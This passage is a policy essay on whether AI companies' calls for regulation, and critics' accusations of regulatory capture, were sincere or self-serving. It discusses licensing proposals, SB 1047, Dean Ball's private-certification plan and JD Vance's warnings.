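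Wilcox also points to Anthropic's links with a network of funders and campaigners. Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, another early backer, helps fund a centre that places journalists in newsrooms to cover AI. The day after Coxon resigned, a communications firm was already seeking interviews for him.

These links deserve disclosure, but they do not show that the money came before the belief in AI risk. Tallinn co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk in 2012, nine years before he invested. People who feared AI put money into both charities and a company that claimed to share their fears, and they now stand to profit if it succeeds. Similarly, a man may believe what he says in interviews that a publicist arranged.

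Sincere warnings would not refute the 2023 critics, because a sincere executive can still propose a rule that shuts out rivals. Sincerity matters more for predicting what companies will do next. A company that truly fears its own technology should keep supporting limits after they start to reduce its revenue, whereas one that raises alarm as marketing should stop.

### The accusation as a lobbying tactic

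Some commentators call it "reverse regulatory capture" when an industry interest alleges capture to defeat regulation. The tactic works because many people distrust large companies. A voter who hears that OpenAI wants a rule may oppose it without asking who would benefit from its defeat.

Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations for this reason, including statements by Andreessen, Yann LeCun and Clément Delangue, the head of the open-model company Hugging Face. They also cite Adler's 2021 study of Boston's taxi market, which found that talk of regulatory capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of ride-for-hire services, from which companies like Uber stood to gain. Taxi regulation often does involve capture through barriers to entry, so an accusation of capture can be both accurate and self-serving.

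In AI, Andreessen Horowitz and Meta had clear interests at stake, and Hugging Face hosts the models that a licence might have restricted. By 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were funding the same campaign against state AI laws. The firm could reply that OpenAI had stopped asking for licences by then, leaving no cartel to resist. But the laws it opposed included transparency laws that mostly spared start-ups, which suggests that it had objected to regulation more than to capture.

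Meta's record is similar. It opposed SB 1047 partly in defense of open models, and less than two years later it kept its own best model closed.

These facts count against the accusers' motives more than against their argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had no such stake, also expected licensing to concentrate the market, and the economic reasoning about fixed costs is equally sound when an investor repeats it. The same caution applies to Birhane and colleagues, who treat "regulation stifles innovation" as a narrative that rationalises capture. A start-up founder who opposed SB 1047 in those words might have been serving the incumbents or might have been worried about legal bills. Their list of mechanisms also includes companies organising smaller firms to oppose a policy, but news coverage rarely shows whether a small firm was organised or acted on its own.

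### Dean Ball on regulatory moats

Some people who distrust an AI regulator doubt that technology companies want one. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that in recent decades the technology industry had been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats". He was then a fellow at several policy organisations, including the free-market Mercatus Center. If he is right, the 2023 prediction was improbable from the start, regardless of what happened in AI.

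He supports the claim only with a footnote citing the legal scholar Lina Khan, who described how Amazon grew by avoiding antitrust law. Amazon is one company, and avoiding an existing law is different from declining to ask for a new one. Microsoft's support for licensing in 2023 is a clear counterexample. Still, the claim describes most of what the large AI companies did in 2024 and 2025, when they worked mainly to avoid legal duties.

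Ball nevertheless opposed a central AI regulator, partly because of capture. He thought regulators tend to defer to the firms they oversee because those firms know more. He worried even more about interests outside the AI industry. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies stand to lose from automation, and any of them could lobby a powerful regulator to slow AI. His example is a requirement that licensed professionals review AI output that competes with their work, and he cites a Nevada bill. This would be the entry-barrier capture George Stigler described, with the AI companies as the newcomers.

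Ball proposed instead that the government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers who chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Liability is the most plausible reason SB 1047 alarmed the large companies, so his plan would offer them something they wanted very much. It includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among certifiers. If those safeguards failed, a plan designed partly to avoid capture would produce capture in the form of weak rules, through the collusion that Hadfield and Clark had warned about.

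### Did the critics defeat the licensing they predicted?

The prediction may have prevented its own fulfilment by prompting officials to act. Officials certainly heard it. In Britain, Andreessen Horowitz submitted evidence to a House of Lords committee studying large language models, and the committee's February 2024 report warned the government to guard against regulatory capture. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, Senator JD Vance worried that rules made under pressure from AI incumbents would benefit the incumbents and not consumers. As vice president, he repeated the point at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the regulation would benefit the public or the incumbent. Ball joined the White House that spring and worked on Trump's AI Action Plan.

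The critics can claim credit only if licensing had a real chance of passing and the capture argument turned legislators against it. The timing weakens that claim, because the Blumenthal–Hawley framework had already stalled by the time Vance spoke. Its sponsors had also heard the objection from Gary Marcus in May 2023 and still proposed a licence.

The companies might also have stopped asking for licences because the accusation of regulatory capture embarrassed them. Altman's reversal is consistent with that. But when he rejected prior approval in 2025, he talked about speed, and OpenAI had by then spent a year opposing or softening binding rules that could not plausibly have shielded it from competitors.

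SB 1047 is a better test because it reached a governor's desk after its opponents had made the capture argument against it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill left out smaller models. If the capture argument had persuaded him, he would have objected that the bill burdened small developers too much.

Another weakness of the self-defeating explanation is that it can excuse almost any failed forecast. An engineer who warns that a bridge will collapse deserves credit if a repair crew then finds and mends the crack, but if the bridge stands without repairs, the warning was probably wrong. In 2023 nobody had to stop the licensing plan, because it never became a bill.

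The prediction may have had a more modest effect on the laws that did pass. Critics argued for two years that regulation would hurt small developers, and each of the main American frontier laws spares these companies from its heaviest duties. But legislators have long tended to exempt small firms, so the exemptions might have been included anyway.

Vance's version of the argument may also have helped block rules other than licences. Within days of his Paris speech, the European Commission dropped a proposal that would have made it easier for consumers to sue over harm from AI. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital policy chief, said the aim was to cut red tape and boost competition, and denied bowing to Vance, according to Tech Brew (2025). Birhane and colleagues would probably class her explanation as a government adopting the industry's framing. If Vance did influence the decision, his warning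 about capture by incumbents helped them avoid a rule that would have made them easier to sue.
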